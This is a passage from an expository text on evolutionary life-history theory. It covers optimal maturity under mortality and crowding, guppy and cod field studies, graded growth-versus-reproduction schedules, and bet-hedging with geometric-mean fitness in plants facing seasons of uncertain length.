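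The increase can't last, and the best size afterward depends on how crowding stops it. If crowding kills more newborns, until only one in 386 survives, r returns to zero, the discount rate drops to 0.05, and the best size rises to 625. If crowding instead raises the hazard equally at every age, the hazard has to return to 0.15 to stop the increase, and the best size never changes.

*Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories* compares such cases in a model that also includes bodily repair. Higher mortality from outside causes can speed up ageing if crowding reduces fertility or juvenile survival. It has no effect on ageing if crowding affects survival equally at all ages, and it can delay ageing if crowding affects the old most.

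Charnov (2009), in *Optimal (plastic) life histories in growing versus stable populations*, added metabolic limits on production and found that the effect of a change in r on the best adult size was hard to predict. Without those limits, the basic rule predicts that a growing population should favour smaller adults than a stable one with the same hazard.

### Guppies above the waterfalls

The best-known field experiment on mortality and maturity uses guppies in the mountain streams of Trinidad. Downstream, guppies live with pike cichlids and other predators. Waterfalls keep these predators out of the upstream sites, where the only other fish is a killifish that sometimes eats guppies. Guppies from the dangerous downstream sites mature younger and smaller than those from upstream.

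Reznick, Shaw and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluation of the Rate of Evolution in Natural Populations of Guppies*, studied guppies that researchers had moved from below a waterfall to a guppy-free stretch above it, in tributaries of two rivers, the Aripo and the El Cedro. Years later they collected descendants of the transplanted fish and guppies from the original site below the falls, and bred both in identical laboratory conditions. They measured the second generation born in the laboratory, so any remaining difference between the groups was probably genetic.

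| Stream, time since transplant | Trait | Below the falls | Transplanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aripo, 11 years (18 generations) | Male age at maturity (days) | 48.6 | 58.2 |
| | Male weight at maturity (mg) | 67.5 | 76.1 |
| | Female age at first litter (days) | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| | Female weight at first litter (mg) | 162.3 | 189.2 |
| El Cedro, 4 years (7 generations) | Male age at maturity (days) | 60.6 | 72.7 |
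| | Female age at first litter (days) | 94.1 | 95.5 |
| El Cedro, 7.5 years (13 generations) | Male age at maturity (days) | 47.3 | 52.5 |
| | Female age at first litter (days) | 75.8 | 80.4 |

In the Aripo, the transplanted males matured about 20% later and 13% heavier than those below the falls, and the transplanted females had fewer, larger young in each litter. In the El Cedro, males had changed within four years. Females there showed no significant change until the later test, and the difference in their age at maturity was still only marginally significant. Reznick and colleagues attribute the slower change in females to lower heritability rather than weaker selection. The traits changed at rates similar to those in artificial breeding experiments, and ten thousand to ten million times faster than typical rates in the fossil record.

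The direction of change fits the marginal rule, but the cause is less obvious. Reznick's group marked and recaptured guppies at seven dangerous and seven safer sites, and found that mortality at the dangerous sites was higher by about the same amount for fish of all sizes. As in the example above, a uniform difference in mortality should not by itself change the best age at maturity.

Reznick, Bassar and colleagues (2019) therefore repeated the transplant and followed it from the start in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedbacks Predict the Time Course of Rapid Life-History Evolution*. In 2008 and 2009 they moved guppies from one dangerous site into four streams without guppies and counted the fish every month. Adult females had about an 87% chance of surviving each month, compared with 57% in earlier studies of dangerous sites, so their hazard had fallen by about three-quarters. If lower mortality were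 the direct cause of later maturity, selection for it should have been strongest at the beginning, but if crowding were the cause, the guppies should have changed only after their numbers had built up.

Males evolved later maturity in all four streams, but only after two to three years. The two streams that began with more fish per square metre reached peak density a year earlier than the other two, and their males also changed a year earlier. Across streams and years, age and size at maturity differed more from the original population where the guppies had been more crowded the year before. By then algae and insects had become scarcer and young guppies were growing more slowly. Crowding reduced births or the survival of the young but did not raise adult mortality. In the worked example, this kind of crowding moves the best size from 81 to 625.

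The evidence comes from only four streams with two lengths of delay, and density rose with time in all of them, so it is difficult to separate the effects of density and time. Reznick and colleagues did test other explanations for the delay. For example, if the right genes had been rare at first, heritable variation in male size should have increased before the change appeared, but it stayed roughly constant in the one stream with a full pedigree. The worked example also leaves out food. Scarcer food reduces production, which by the marginal rule alone would favour a smaller size, so the rule explains the delay better than it predicts how much the guppies should change.

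### Fishing and early maturity

Fishing resembles predation on a huge scale, and many heavily fished stocks now mature younger and smaller than they used to. *Intense Habitat-Specific Fisheries-Induced Selection at the Molecular Pan I Locus* reports that in one major fishery, the length at which a cod has a 50% chance of maturing fell by about 0.9 centimetres a year.

Evolution is only one possible reason for earlier maturity. *Otolith “spawning zones” across multiple Atlantic cod populations* explains that fishing Northeast Arctic cod also leaves more food for the survivors, which then grow faster and mature earlier without any genetic change. Its reconstruction of the stock's history shows faster growth alongside earlier maturity, which fits this explanation. Evolution and this growth response can also occur together and over different periods.

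Biologists try to separate evolution from the effects of faster growth with a maturation reaction norm, a curve that gives the chance of maturing at each combination of age and size. *Probabilistic maturation reaction norms assessed from mark–recaptures of wild fish* describes the reasoning. Fish that mature early only because they are growing faster move to a different point on the same curve, whereas evolution should shift the curve itself. The decline of 0.9 centimetres a year is such a shift, which supports evolution, but an environmental change that affects maturation other than through growth could also shift the curve.

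*Centurial Variation in Size at Maturity of Eastern Baltic Cod* casts doubt on the idea that fishing has caused much evolution. Size at maturity in that stock followed growth conditions over about a century. Only about 20% of the variation in size at maturity among cod is heritable, and cod off North America have remained genetically stable through centuries of fishing. Harvested populations also don't always mature earlier. *Reaction norm analysis reveals rapid shifts toward delayed maturation* (Gíslason, Heino and colleagues, 2019) found that yellow perch in Lake Erie had shifted towards later maturation despite being fished.

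A ten-year laboratory experiment with guppies has now controlled the fishing. In *Fast Phenotypic and Genetic Changes in Life History and Mortality*, Diaz Pauli, Mach and colleagues (2026) kept nine mixed-age populations in large tanks. They removed only fish longer than 16 millimetres from three populations, only shorter fish from another three, and fish of any size from the remaining three. They usually harvested every six weeks, taking on average about 40% of the targeted size class. Between two periods of this harvesting, they harvested every population in the same way, regardless of size, and then stopped for a time to see whether the differences between the groups would disappear.

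By the end of the second period, fish from the tanks that lost large individuals were maturing at shorter lengths than fish from the tanks that lost small ones. At a given length, the odds of being mature were about 100 times higher for males and 13 times higher for females. Much of the difference was not genetic. Descendants of both groups, raised for two generations in identical conditions, differed by less than half a millimetre in length at the usual age of maturity. Fish became shorter under all three regimes, and the experiment had no unharvested population for comparison. It therefore supports some evolution towards earlier maturity when fishers take large fish, but less than the differences between the tanks would suggest.

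Diaz Pauli and colleagues write that theory predicts earlier maturation even if fishing affected all sizes equally, whereas Reznick's group expected no change from uniform mortality. Both can be right, depending on how crowding works. In a fishery where the loss of adults lets more young survive, r stays near zero while μ rises, and selection favors earlier maturity. If deaths from fishing replace deaths from crowding at all ages, the favored age at maturity stays the same.

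### A ratio that barely varies between species

Comparisons between species are another way to test whether mortality sets the age at maturity. *Reproductive constraints and the evolution of life histories with indeterminate growth* (Charnov, Turner and Winemiller, 2001) discusses a pattern in fish and other animals that keep growing after they begin to breed. Age at maturity divided by average adult lifespan is roughly the same across these species, even among species that differ greatly in both.

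The marginal rule suggests why. Without maintenance, P(w) = aw^0.75, and a body that starts very small reaches size (at/4)⁴ at age t. P′(w) is then 3/t, whatever the value of a. In a stable population the organism matures when 3/t equals μ, at an age of 3/μ, or three times the adult life expectancy. Fast and slow growers therefore mature at very different sizes but at the same ratio of age at maturity to adult life expectancy. If intake rose with the ⅔ power of size, the ratio would be two instead of three. With maintenance included, the ratio is no longer constant. In the worked example, it is 1.2 at the lower hazard and 1.5 at the higher one.

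Charnov and colleagues use a more elaborate model, in which growth continues after maturity and natural selection adjusts both the age at first breeding and the productive capacity of the cells. They report that the best life histories in this model have the right numerical values for the ratio and for similar ratios. Charnov and Gillooly later used the model in *Size and Temperature in the Evolution of Fish Life Histories* to predict how age at maturity, adult mortality and reproductive effort should vary with temperature and size.

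We would expect a constant ratio if species adjust their age at maturity to the mortality they face, but the ratio doesn't establish that mortality is the cause. Early breeding can itself shorten life, because energy that goes into eggs cannot go into repair, and courtship can be dangerous. In the ten-year guppy experiment, the populations that lost their large fish to harvesting also had a higher death rate from other causes, about 7% a week against 4% in the other populations. Species that mature early may therefore die young partly because they mature early, which would also make the two correlated.

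## Why many organisms grow and reproduce at once

A cod or an oak keeps growing for many years after it first breeds. None of the models so far allows this, because in all of them the organism puts everything into its own body until it reaches a certain size, then puts everything into offspring. Biologists have found several conditions under which a gradual shift from growth to reproduction does better. The next section covers one of them, uncertainty about the length of the season. The others apply even if the environment is perfectly predictable.

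### When each extra unit of reproduction adds less

A single switch from growth to reproduction is optimal if the number of offspring is proportional to the energy spent on them, but often it is not. Johansson, Brännström and colleagues (2018) list several reasons in *Twelve fundamental life histories evolving through allocation-dependent fecundity and survival*. Eggs from the same mother may compete with each other for food, and a water flea's brood chamber holds a limited number of young. In one cactus species, insects destroy a larger fraction of the flowers when the plant makes more of them.

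An organism puts an amount c of its production into reproduction each year, which yields φ(c) offspring. The rest goes into growth, so dw/dt = P(w) − c, where w is again body size and P(w) is yearly production. If returns diminish, each extra unit of c adds fewer offspring than the one before. Let η = −cφ″(c)/φ′(c), the percentage by which the yield of the last unit falls when c rises by 1%. The number of offspring is proportional to investment if η is zero, but if η is 0.5, quadrupling investment only doubles the number of offspring.

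To find the best schedule, suppose the organism holds back one unit of reproduction today and uses it a short time later. Three things happen in the meantime:

- The unit serves as body tissue and adds to production at the rate P′(w).
- The value of any offspring it will yield falls at the discount rate, r + μ.
- If the organism is raising its investment, which grows at the rate (dc/dt)/c, the yield of the last unit falls at η times that rate.

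On the best schedule the organism cannot gain by moving a unit either later or earlier, so the gain must equal the two losses:

P′(w) − η(dc/dt)/c = r + μ.

Tannira and Bettencourt derive this rule from the Euler-Lotka equation. If η is zero, c disappears and the marginal rule P′(w) = r + μ is left. Only one size satisfies it, so the organism grows as fast as it can to that size and then switches. If η is greater than zero, the rule says how fast investment in reproduction should rise at each size:

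(dc/dt)/c = (P′(w) − r − μ)/η.

The organism from the previous section has P(w) = w^0.75 − 0.1w and lives in a stable population with a hazard of 0.05. With proportional returns, it should grow to size 625 in 23.5 years and then switch to reproduction. If η is instead 0.75, returns diminish so steeply that doubling the investment yields only 19% more offspring. This value of η gives a simple solution, in which the organism should always put a tenth of its body weight into reproduction each year.

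| Body size | Age on the graded schedule (years) | Share of production going to reproduction | Age if everything goes to growth (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11% | 0 |
| 16 | 5.8 | 25% | 4.7 |
| 81 | 13.9 | 43% | 10.1 |
| 256 | 27.7 | 67% | 16.2 |
| 625 | never quite reached | approaches 100% | 23.5 |

The final size is the same as before, because the η term is zero once investment stops rising. But only a quarter of those that start to grow reach size 256, so most die while still growing. A single abrupt switch now does much worse. Even at the best size for it, 39, the organism would leave 24% fewer offspring than on the graded schedule. If it waited until 625, it would leave only about half as many.

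In this example the organism breeds from birth, which is unrealistic. The formula causes this by making the first tiny investment in reproduction almost infinitely productive. Johansson and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the number of offspring a unit of energy can yield. Tannira and Bettencourt suggest an S-shaped φ, in which small investments yield little, moderate ones yield a lot, and further increases add progressively less. With this φ, the organism grows without breeding until it reaches a threshold size, then jumps to a substantial investment in reproduction and gradually increases it.

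### The same rule for a household's savings

Economists call this condition the Keynes–Ramsey rule. In their version, a household divides its income between consumption and capital to maximize its satisfaction over time. The return on capital after depreciation replaces P′(w), the household's impatience replaces r + μ, and η measures how quickly the satisfaction from an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption rises.

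Suppose capital returns 7% a year and the household discounts the future at 2%. If η is 2, its consumption should grow by (7 − 2)/2 = 2.5% a year. If η is 0.5, consumption should grow by 10% a year, which means starting from a much lower level. As η approaches zero, the household consumes less at the start and increases its consumption faster later. In the limit it consumes nothing until the return has fallen to 2%, like the saver in the previous section.

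The rule also explains why poor households can look impatient. A household that needs nine units of consumption to survive and has ten can save only from the tenth, and giving up part of that unit is a large sacrifice. In Tannira and Bettencourt's version of the rule with a subsistence level, this household's consumption should grow only a tenth as fast as it would without the minimum. An observer who ignored the minimum would conclude that the household cares little about the future, even though it has the same discount rate as a rich household.

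### When reproduction is dangerous

Breeding can also raise the risk of death, and the increase need not be proportional to investment either. Johansson and colleagues point out that small gonads may do a fish little harm, but large ones can crowd the organs it needs to survive, so the risk rises more and more steeply with investment. By contrast, a fish that migrates a long way to spawn takes most of the risk to lay its first few eggs, and laying more adds little.

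Their model includes both curves. The number of offspring depends on how much energy the organism puts into them, and the hazard depends on the share of its production that goes to them. For each combination of curve shapes, a computer found the share at each body size that gives the most offspring over a lifetime.

The results follow from comparing every share of its resources that an organism of a given size could put into reproduction. A larger share produces more offspring now but fewer later, because the organism will be smaller and more likely to die. If each increase in the share adds fewer offspring now and takes away more later ones than the last increase did, the best share is between nothing and everything, and it changes smoothly as the organism grows. If each increase adds more offspring now and takes away fewer later ones, the best share is always nothing or everything, so the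 organism has to jump from one to the other. If the gain and the loss from each increase both grow, or both shrink, the best schedule can combine a jump with a gradual change.

Johansson and colleagues found twelve types of schedule. Reproduction can begin with a jump, or gradually at an increasing or a decreasing rate. Its share of production can reach 100% in any of the same three ways, or never reach it. A fixed requirement, such as a minimum investment before any young can survive, has much the same effect as accelerating returns and favors a jump.

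A few species fit the theory. Pollinators prefer the larger flower displays of yuccas and their relatives, so returns accelerate, and *Yucca whipplei* flowers once and dies. The cactus that loses flowers to insects has diminishing returns and a graded schedule. But other causes can lead to the same schedules. Johansson and colleagues note that seasons of random length or animals that eat the plant can also produce a jump followed by a gradual rise. Biologists therefore can't infer the shape of the returns from the schedule alone.

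### Seasons that repeat

Animals that live through several winters can benefit from continuing to grow even if returns to reproduction are strictly proportional to investment. Suppose that winter kills one animal in five, summer kills none, and the population is stable. Suppose also that each extra gram of body mass lets an animal produce 0.22 more grams of offspring every summer. If the animal gains a gram in spring and then stops growing, that gram is worth 0.22 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 1.1 grams of offspring. A gram gained on the last day of autumn is worth only 0.88, because the animal has missed that summer's production and may not survive the winter. A gram of offspring is worth 1 on either date, so the animal should grow in spring and breed later in the season.

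If the animal survives to the next spring, it should grow again. But because it is now larger, an extra gram adds slightly less to production, so it grows for a shorter part of the season. Growth stops when an extra gram adds only 0.2 to production each summer, which makes that gram worth 1 in spring. On any day the animal puts everything into either growth or offspring, but over a year it does both, and the share going to growth falls gradually from year to year. If all deaths occurred in summer at a steady rate, a gram gained in autumn would be worth as much as one gained the following spring, and the animal would switch permanently from growth to reproduction.

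Kozłowski and Uchmański (1987) developed a full model of this kind in *Optimal individual growth and reproduction in perennial species with indeterminate growth*. In the model, the best fraction of the season to spend on growth falls with age and size, which produces an S-shaped growth curve. If winters are very dangerous, it is often best to breed in the first year and spend most of each later season on reproduction, so adults stay small. The model fitted field data well for the three species tested, two molluscs and a fish.

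Kozłowski and Teriokhin (1999), in *Allocation of energy between growth and reproduction*, added ageing and separate hazards for the good and bad seasons. If the hazard rises with age, animals should grow for several years after maturity and then stop. Without ageing, they should approach a final size without ever reaching it. Their growth curve is then close to Bertalanffy's equation, the standard description of growth in fish, in which the remaining distance to the maximum length shrinks by the same percentage each year. Growth slows in the model even though nothing physically limits size, because animals put a larger share of their surplus energy into reproduction every year. Biologists often attribute the slowdown to a physical limit instead. The model also predicts that animals do much of their growing after maturity if the bad season is much more dangerous than the good one.

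The order of growth and breeding within a season depends on when the young have the best chance of surviving. If young born in spring do much better than those born in autumn, an animal may do best to breed first and grow afterwards. Seasons can even favor skipping breeding in some years if the risk of death doesn't rise in proportion to investment in reproduction. Johansson and colleagues describe a model of perennial plants by Klinkhamer, Kubo and Iwasa in which this risk rises steeply with the first investment in seed and more slowly after that, so the plants do best to flower only in some years, and heavily when they do, as many trees do in mast years.

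### Limits on turning resources into offspring

Even if returns are proportional, an organism may not be able to make offspring fast enough to use everything it produces. The annual plant in the earlier example produces 810 grams of new material a day when it switches on day 90. Suppose that its flower buds weigh one gram that day and can grow by at most 30% a day. After ten days they would weigh about 20 grams, and the plant would have wasted almost all the sugar it made in that time. The buds must weigh 2,700 grams to absorb 810 grams a day, and they take about 26 days to reach that weight. The plant should therefore start them weeks before day 90. While the buds are small, they can use only a small part of what the plant produces, and the rest is best used to make leaves. Kozłowski and Ziółko showed in 1988 that a gradual transition is optimal if the maximum rate of reproductive growth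 is limited.

Needing a second nutrient can also make a plant grow and reproduce at once. McMorris and Ledder (2025), in *Optimal allocation of two resources in annual plants*, modelled a plant whose shoots collect carbon and whose roots collect nitrogen. Shoots and roots need both to grow, but fruits need only carbon. In an earlier model by Iwasa and Roughgarden, which included only carbon, the plant first makes up any shortage of shoots or roots, then grows both in balance, and finally makes only fruit. Including nitrogen adds a phase just before the fruit-only one, in which the plant grows shoots and fruits together.

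A plant has a limited amount of nitrogen each day, so each extra gram of carbon it puts into shoots produces less new shoot than the one before. As the season goes on, the shadow value of shoots falls, and it is best to shift carbon to the fruits gradually. The first grams each day are the last to shift because they still make shoots efficiently. This gradual shift requires returns that diminish within the day. In Lindh and colleagues' model, returns diminished only as the plant got larger, so the switch remained abrupt.

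Some biologists criticise models of this type because a sudden switch from growth to reproduction is unrealistic. McMorris and Ledder see the mixed phase in their model as evidence that it is valid, but this evidence is modest because several other assumptions also produce a mixed phase. McMorris and Ledder also assume that fruits need no nitrogen, which is roughly true of a watermelon but not of seeds and nuts.

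### Stored reserves

Plants and animals can also store resources instead of growing or reproducing. In Mironchenko and Kozłowski (2011), *Optimal allocation patterns and optimal seed mass of a perennial plant*, everything a plant makes first enters a store of sugar and starch, which the plant later turns into leaves or seeds. Leaves, seeds and stores each have a shadow value, and the plant should put its resources into whichever has the highest. Before winter, stores have the highest value because leaves would die. Shortly before spring, leaves do, so the plant should begin to sprout while the weather is still poor.

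If stores never shrink and the plant cannot die before a known end of life, the best schedule is always to reproduce once, at the end. Stored sugar can become seed at any later date, and until then the plant can use it to regrow leaves in spring, so making seed early gains nothing and gives up future growth. In one simulation, a plant with a five-year life regrows from its reserves each spring, refills them before each winter and makes seed only in the fifth season. Repeated reproduction appears only if stores decay or are eaten, or if the plant may die early, because these risks give it a reason to use resources sooner.

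Capital breeders reproduce using stored reserves, while income breeders use current food. According to *Seasonality in offspring value* (2015), reserves should be more important for larger animals, because further growth adds little to their production. A smaller animal would do better to spend its time growing than building up reserves.

Chiariello and Roughgarden (1984), in *Storage Allocation in Seasonal Races of an Annual Plant*, tested a storage model on a grassland herb with an autumn race and a spring race. The model predicted that only the autumn race should store carbon, and measurements of sugar and starch agreed. The difference came from how fast each race loses seed mass, since a plant whose seeds are at risk can do better by storing sugar and converting it to seed late. The test compared only two races, and the agreement was qualitative.

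### Schedules measured in the field

The largest collection of measured schedules for perennial plants is in *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants*. Wenk and Falster searched for every study that tracked how the share of surplus energy going to reproduction changes with size or age, and found only 21 populations for which they could judge the schedule's shape.

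| Shape of the schedule | Number of populations |
|---|---|
| Jumps to 100% at first reproduction | 2 |
| Reaches its maximum within a few years | 3 |
| Rises gradually to a plateau | 8 |
| Still rising at the largest sizes | 5 |
| Rises, then falls late in life | 3 |

Nineteen of the 21 plant species have schedules that are graded in some way. The proportion among all species may differ, because researchers didn't choose these plants at random, and hundreds of other species are known to flower once and die. But the single switch is clearly not the normal pattern in perennials. Long-lived palms and beeches begin by putting only 5–9% of their surplus into reproduction, whereas two lupins and a blueberry begin with about 20%.

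The models above have trouble explaining two features of the data. In plants that breed repeatedly, the share of resources going to reproduction usually peaks at 40–70%, while in most of Johansson and colleagues' types it eventually reaches 100%. Measurement error may explain part of the gap, because most studies leave out flowers and fruit parts that the plant sheds, which make up 15% to 99% of the resources used in reproduction. The three schedules in which the share falls late in life are a bigger problem, because it never falls in Johansson and colleagues' model. They mention another model, by McNamara and colleagues, in which damage builds up with age and old organisms do best to put less into reproduction.

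In the fir *Abies mariesii*, the reproductive schedule varies with altitude. It levels off at low altitude, keeps rising at middle altitude and falls late in life at high altitude. Trees matured earlier and put more into reproduction where mortality was higher, which agrees with the marginal rule.

For annual plants, King and Roughgarden's 1983 test, described earlier, supports the simple model's date for the switch but not its abruptness.

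### Plants as collections of shoots

Fox (1992) raised a more basic objection in *Annual Plant Life Histories and the Paradigm of Resource Allocation*. Fox argued that all these models predict periods of pure growth and pure reproduction because they treat a plant as two independent compartments, one for growth and one for reproduction, and let it put resources into either. Relaxing other simplifications made no qualitative difference. Real plants consist of repeated units, such as a length of stem with a leaf and a bud, and *Demography of Plants* (1974) treats a plant as a population of these units, with its own births and deaths. A complete switch from growth to reproduction would require that leaf buds and flower buds never draw sugar at the same time, and that the stems and small leaves that come with flowers never produce more sugar than they use. Fox thought both conditions unlikely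 to hold in many plants.

The second condition matters less than it seems. Suppose a fifth of what the annual plant puts into flowering shoots becomes green tissue as productive as ordinary leaves, so that each gram yields 0.8 grams of seed and 0.2 grams of leaf. Growing only leaf is still better when leaf is worth more than seed, and flowering is better when leaf is worth less. The plant therefore still has one best time to switch from leafy to flowering shoots, which moves only from day 90 to day 89. But its green parts would grow by another 25% after the switch, so an observer who weighed the plant would see it growing and reproducing at once.

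Fox's first condition is a bigger problem for the models. If leaf buds that have already formed keep drawing sugar, the plant cannot change its allocation abruptly, even when it would benefit from doing so. Its supply of buds can also limit it more than its supply of sugar. *Arabidopsis lyrata*, a small perennial herb, may be an example. *Timing of shoot development transitions affects degree of perenniality in Arabidopsis lyrata* considers the hypothesis that only buds that have not yet begun to make leaves can become flowering stems. If so, a plant with many leafy shoots would have few flowering stems even with plenty of sugar, and a model of it would have to include the number of buds as well as the amount of sugar.

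Fox's objection doesn't remove the basic tradeoff between offspring now and the offspring a larger body could produce later. It does undermine the prediction that organisms switch abruptly from growth to reproduction, along with the assumption that a plant that grows and reproduces at once must have diminishing returns.

### A stock that grows at a steady rate

Diminishing returns also change the earlier result that an agent with a steadily growing stock and a steady hazard should spend everything at once or never, but only if the returns fall steeply enough.

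Suppose the stock grows by 10% a year and the hazard is 2%, with no other discounting. An agent that postpones its whole spending plan by a year can spend about 10% more at every stage. With η = 0.5, this raises the plan's value by about 5%, while the risk of loss lowers it by only 2%. Postponing therefore always looks better, and there is still no best time to start. The two effects balance at η = 0.8. When η is higher, the agent should start spending immediately and spend a fixed fraction of its stock each year.

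| η | Best policy | Growth of the stock per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always wait | 10% |
| 0.5 | Always wait | 10% |
| 1 | Spend 2% of the stock each year | 8% |
| 2 | Spend 6% of the stock each year | 4% |

An agent that values a thousand copies of something a thousand times as much as one copy has an η of zero and keeps waiting to spend. If an agent soon has nearly enough of whatever it values, its η is high, and it starts spending on the first day while its stock continues to grow.

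## Uncertain seasons and bet-hedging

The models so far assume that members of a lineage die independently at hazard μ, so in a lineage of many thousands, almost the same fraction dies every year. A drought or an early frost, by contrast, can kill every member in the same week. When an annual plant cannot predict how long its season will last, the best time to make seeds therefore depends on whether its relatives would die at the same time it does.

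### Risks that average out and risks that multiply

The annual plant from the earlier examples weighs one gram at the start and grows by 10% a day. In a season of 100 days, it should make only leaves until day 90 and only seeds after that. Now suppose that the season lasts 80 days in half of all years and 100 days in the other half, and that no cue predicts which it will be. The table gives the plant's yield in grams of seed for several switching days. The arithmetic mean is half the sum of the two yields, and the geometric mean is the square root of their product.

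| Day of switch | Seed in an 80-day season | Seed in a 100-day season | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1,097 | 3,290 | 2,193 | 1,899 |
| 73.8 | 993 | 4,207 | 2,600 | 2,044 |
| 78 | 488 | 5,369 | 2,929 | 1,619 |
| 80 | 0 | 5,962 | 2,981 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | 8,103 | 4,052 | 0 |

Switching from growth to reproduction on day 90 gives the highest arithmetic mean seed output, even though a plant that does so leaves no seed in a short season. Switching just before day 74 gives the highest geometric mean.

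When season length varies from spot to spot, a lineage's failures average out within each year. For example, half the hollows in a valley might dry out on day 80 and half on day 100, with the early ones changing at random each year and seeds scattering among all of them. In a lineage of a thousand plants that switch to reproduction on day 90, about 500 die without seed and the rest make 8,103 grams each. The lineage gets close to 4,052 grams per plant every year, far more than the 2,600 grams of a lineage that switches on day 73.8.

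If instead the rain stops over the whole valley at once, every plant in the day-90 lineage has the same luck. If 2,000 grams of seed produce one new seedling on average, the lineage multiplies by about 4 in each long year and by zero in each short one, so it dies out in the first short year. Its chance of lasting ten years is 1 in 1,024. Yet its expected size after ten years is 1,163 times its starting size, because in the one case in 1,024 where it survives, it has multiplied by 1.2 million. Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, showed more generally that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches one.

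The lineage that switches on day 73.8 halves in short years and slightly more than doubles in long ones. Over one short year and one long year, it grows by about 4%, or 2% a year.

### Why the geometric mean decides

Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the factors by which a lineage multiplies in successive years. After t years its size is

N(t) = N(0) × λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ_t.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

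ln N(t) = ln N(0) + ln λ₁ + ln λ₂ + … + ln λ_t.

If the years are independent draws from the same distribution, the average of ln λ approaches its expected value as t grows. In the long run, the lineage therefore multiplies each year by e raised to the expected value of ln λ. This is the geometric mean of λ, which biologists call geometric mean fitness. A single zero among the factors makes the whole product zero. According to Keiding (1974), *Extinction and exponential growth in random environments*, a population in a randomly varying environment will eventually go extinct when the expected logarithm of offspring number is below zero, which can happen even if the expected number is above one.

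The first well-known use of this reasoning concerned seeds rather than flowering dates. Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, asked what fraction of an annual plant's seeds should germinate each year and what fraction should lie dormant in the soil. Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, set out the simplest version. In a good year, which has probability p, each seed that germinates yields Y new seeds. In a bad year it yields none. A dormant seed survives to the next year with probability V. If a fraction q germinates, the stock of seeds multiplies by (1 − q)V + qY in a good year and by (1 − q)V in a bad one. The expected logarithm is

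p ln[(1 − q)V + qY] + (1 − p) ln[(1 − q)V].

Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q = (pY − V)/(Y − V).

With Law and Xue's values of four new seeds per plant and 90% survival for dormant seeds, the best fraction of seeds to germinate each year is about 0.35 when half the years are good.

| Fraction germinating | Growth factor, good year | Growth factor, bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
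|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 1.21 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.35 | 1.99 | 0.59 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| 0.60 | 2.76 | 0.36 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

Rees (1994) explains why plant types at both ends of the table die out. A type without dormancy has the highest average growth but disappears the first time reproduction fails, while one that never germinates dies out as its seeds decay. When each plant produces very many seeds, the best fraction of seeds to germinate is close to p, the chance of a good year. With 400 seeds per plant, it would be 0.499.

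This is the standard example of bet-hedging, which *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* defines as a strategy that reduces the variance of fitness but also lowers its arithmetic mean. Switching on day 73.8 instead of day 90 fits the definition too, because it lowers the average yield by more than a third but ensures that the yield is never zero.

The geometric mean describes long-run growth, but a small lineage may die out first. A lineage of ten plants that switch on day 73.8 has positive long-run growth, but four short years in a row would reduce it to fewer than one plant. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (2025) finds that the probability of survival also depends on how much the logarithm of the growth rate varies, and on the details of the model. It cites work by Weissman and colleagues in which, in populations of about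 a hundred, the type with the lower geometric mean was more likely to take over when the two types' means differed by about 0.01.

### Risks that relatives partly share

Most real risks lie between the separate hollows and the valley-wide drought. A cold spell kills some plants of a lineage but spares those on a south-facing slope, and grazing animals kill plants more or less one at a time. Koshkin, Zalles and colleagues, in *Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness*, use a formula that the biologists Frank and Slatkin developed for such cases. The type with the better chance of taking over is the one with the larger value of

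m − ρσ²/(2m),

where m is the mean seed yield, σ² its variance, and ρ the correlation between the lifetimes of plants of the same type. If ρ is zero, only the mean counts. If ρ is one, the formula approximates the geometric mean. For the switch on day 73.8 it gives 2,103, against a true value of 2,044. For the switch on day 90 it gives 2,026 when the true value is zero, so it is a poor guide where total failure is possible.

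Koshkin and colleagues therefore use the power mean, which raises each yield to the power α, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/α. With α = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as α approaches zero it becomes the geometric mean. They show that α corresponds to 1 − ρ. For the plant with seasons of 80 or 100 days, the best single switch is on day 90 as long as the correlation ρ is below about 0.42. Above that, it jumps to about day 76, then moves to day 73.8 as ρ rises to one. A moderate amount of shared risk is thus enough that the schedule with the highest average yield is no longer the best.

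The power mean is closely related to the diminishing returns of the previous section. If fitness depends on seed yield raised to the power α, then η = 1 − α = ρ, so the value of the last gram of seed falls by ρ% when the season's total rises by 1%. Shared risk therefore makes each further gram worth less than the one before, even if seed yield is strictly proportional to the sugar used to make it.

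### Seasons of random length

This explains the earlier disagreement over whether plants should switch gradually when the season's length is random. The abrupt switch that Amir and Cohen found applies to plants that maximise their average yield. In the same model, plants that maximise the average logarithm of their yield should make leaves and seeds at the same time for a rather long period, which lowers the average yield but also its variance and the danger of extinction.

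King and Roughgarden found the gradual schedule in *Graded allocation between vegetative and reproductive growth for annual plants* (1982). Lenhart and Workman restate this model in *Basic optimal control problems*. Leaves and seeds grow as in Cohen's plant, but the plant maximises the logarithm of its seed weight, summed over every moment at which the season might end.

In the season of known length, a gram of seed always had a shadow value of one, and the falling value of leaf crossed it only once. When the season's length is uncertain, the value of seed falls too, because each further gram adds proportionally less to a larger crop and fewer possible end dates remain at which it could help. The two values can stay equal for a while, and during that time a mixture of leaf and seed is best. The best share of production to put into seed then equals the weight of seed divided by the weight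 of leaves, stems and roots. A plant whose seeds weigh 40% as much as its vegetative part should put 40% of its production into seed.

Suppose the season of the plant with R = 0.1 is certain to last 60 days and may then end with equal probability at any time up to day 100. If all its relatives share the same season, the best schedule has four parts:

- Until day 59, it makes only leaves.
- From day 59 to about day 63, it makes only seeds, so that it will have something to show if the season ends at once.
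- From day 63 to day 72, it makes both, and the share going to seed rises from 37% to 56%.
- From day 72 until the end, it makes only seeds.

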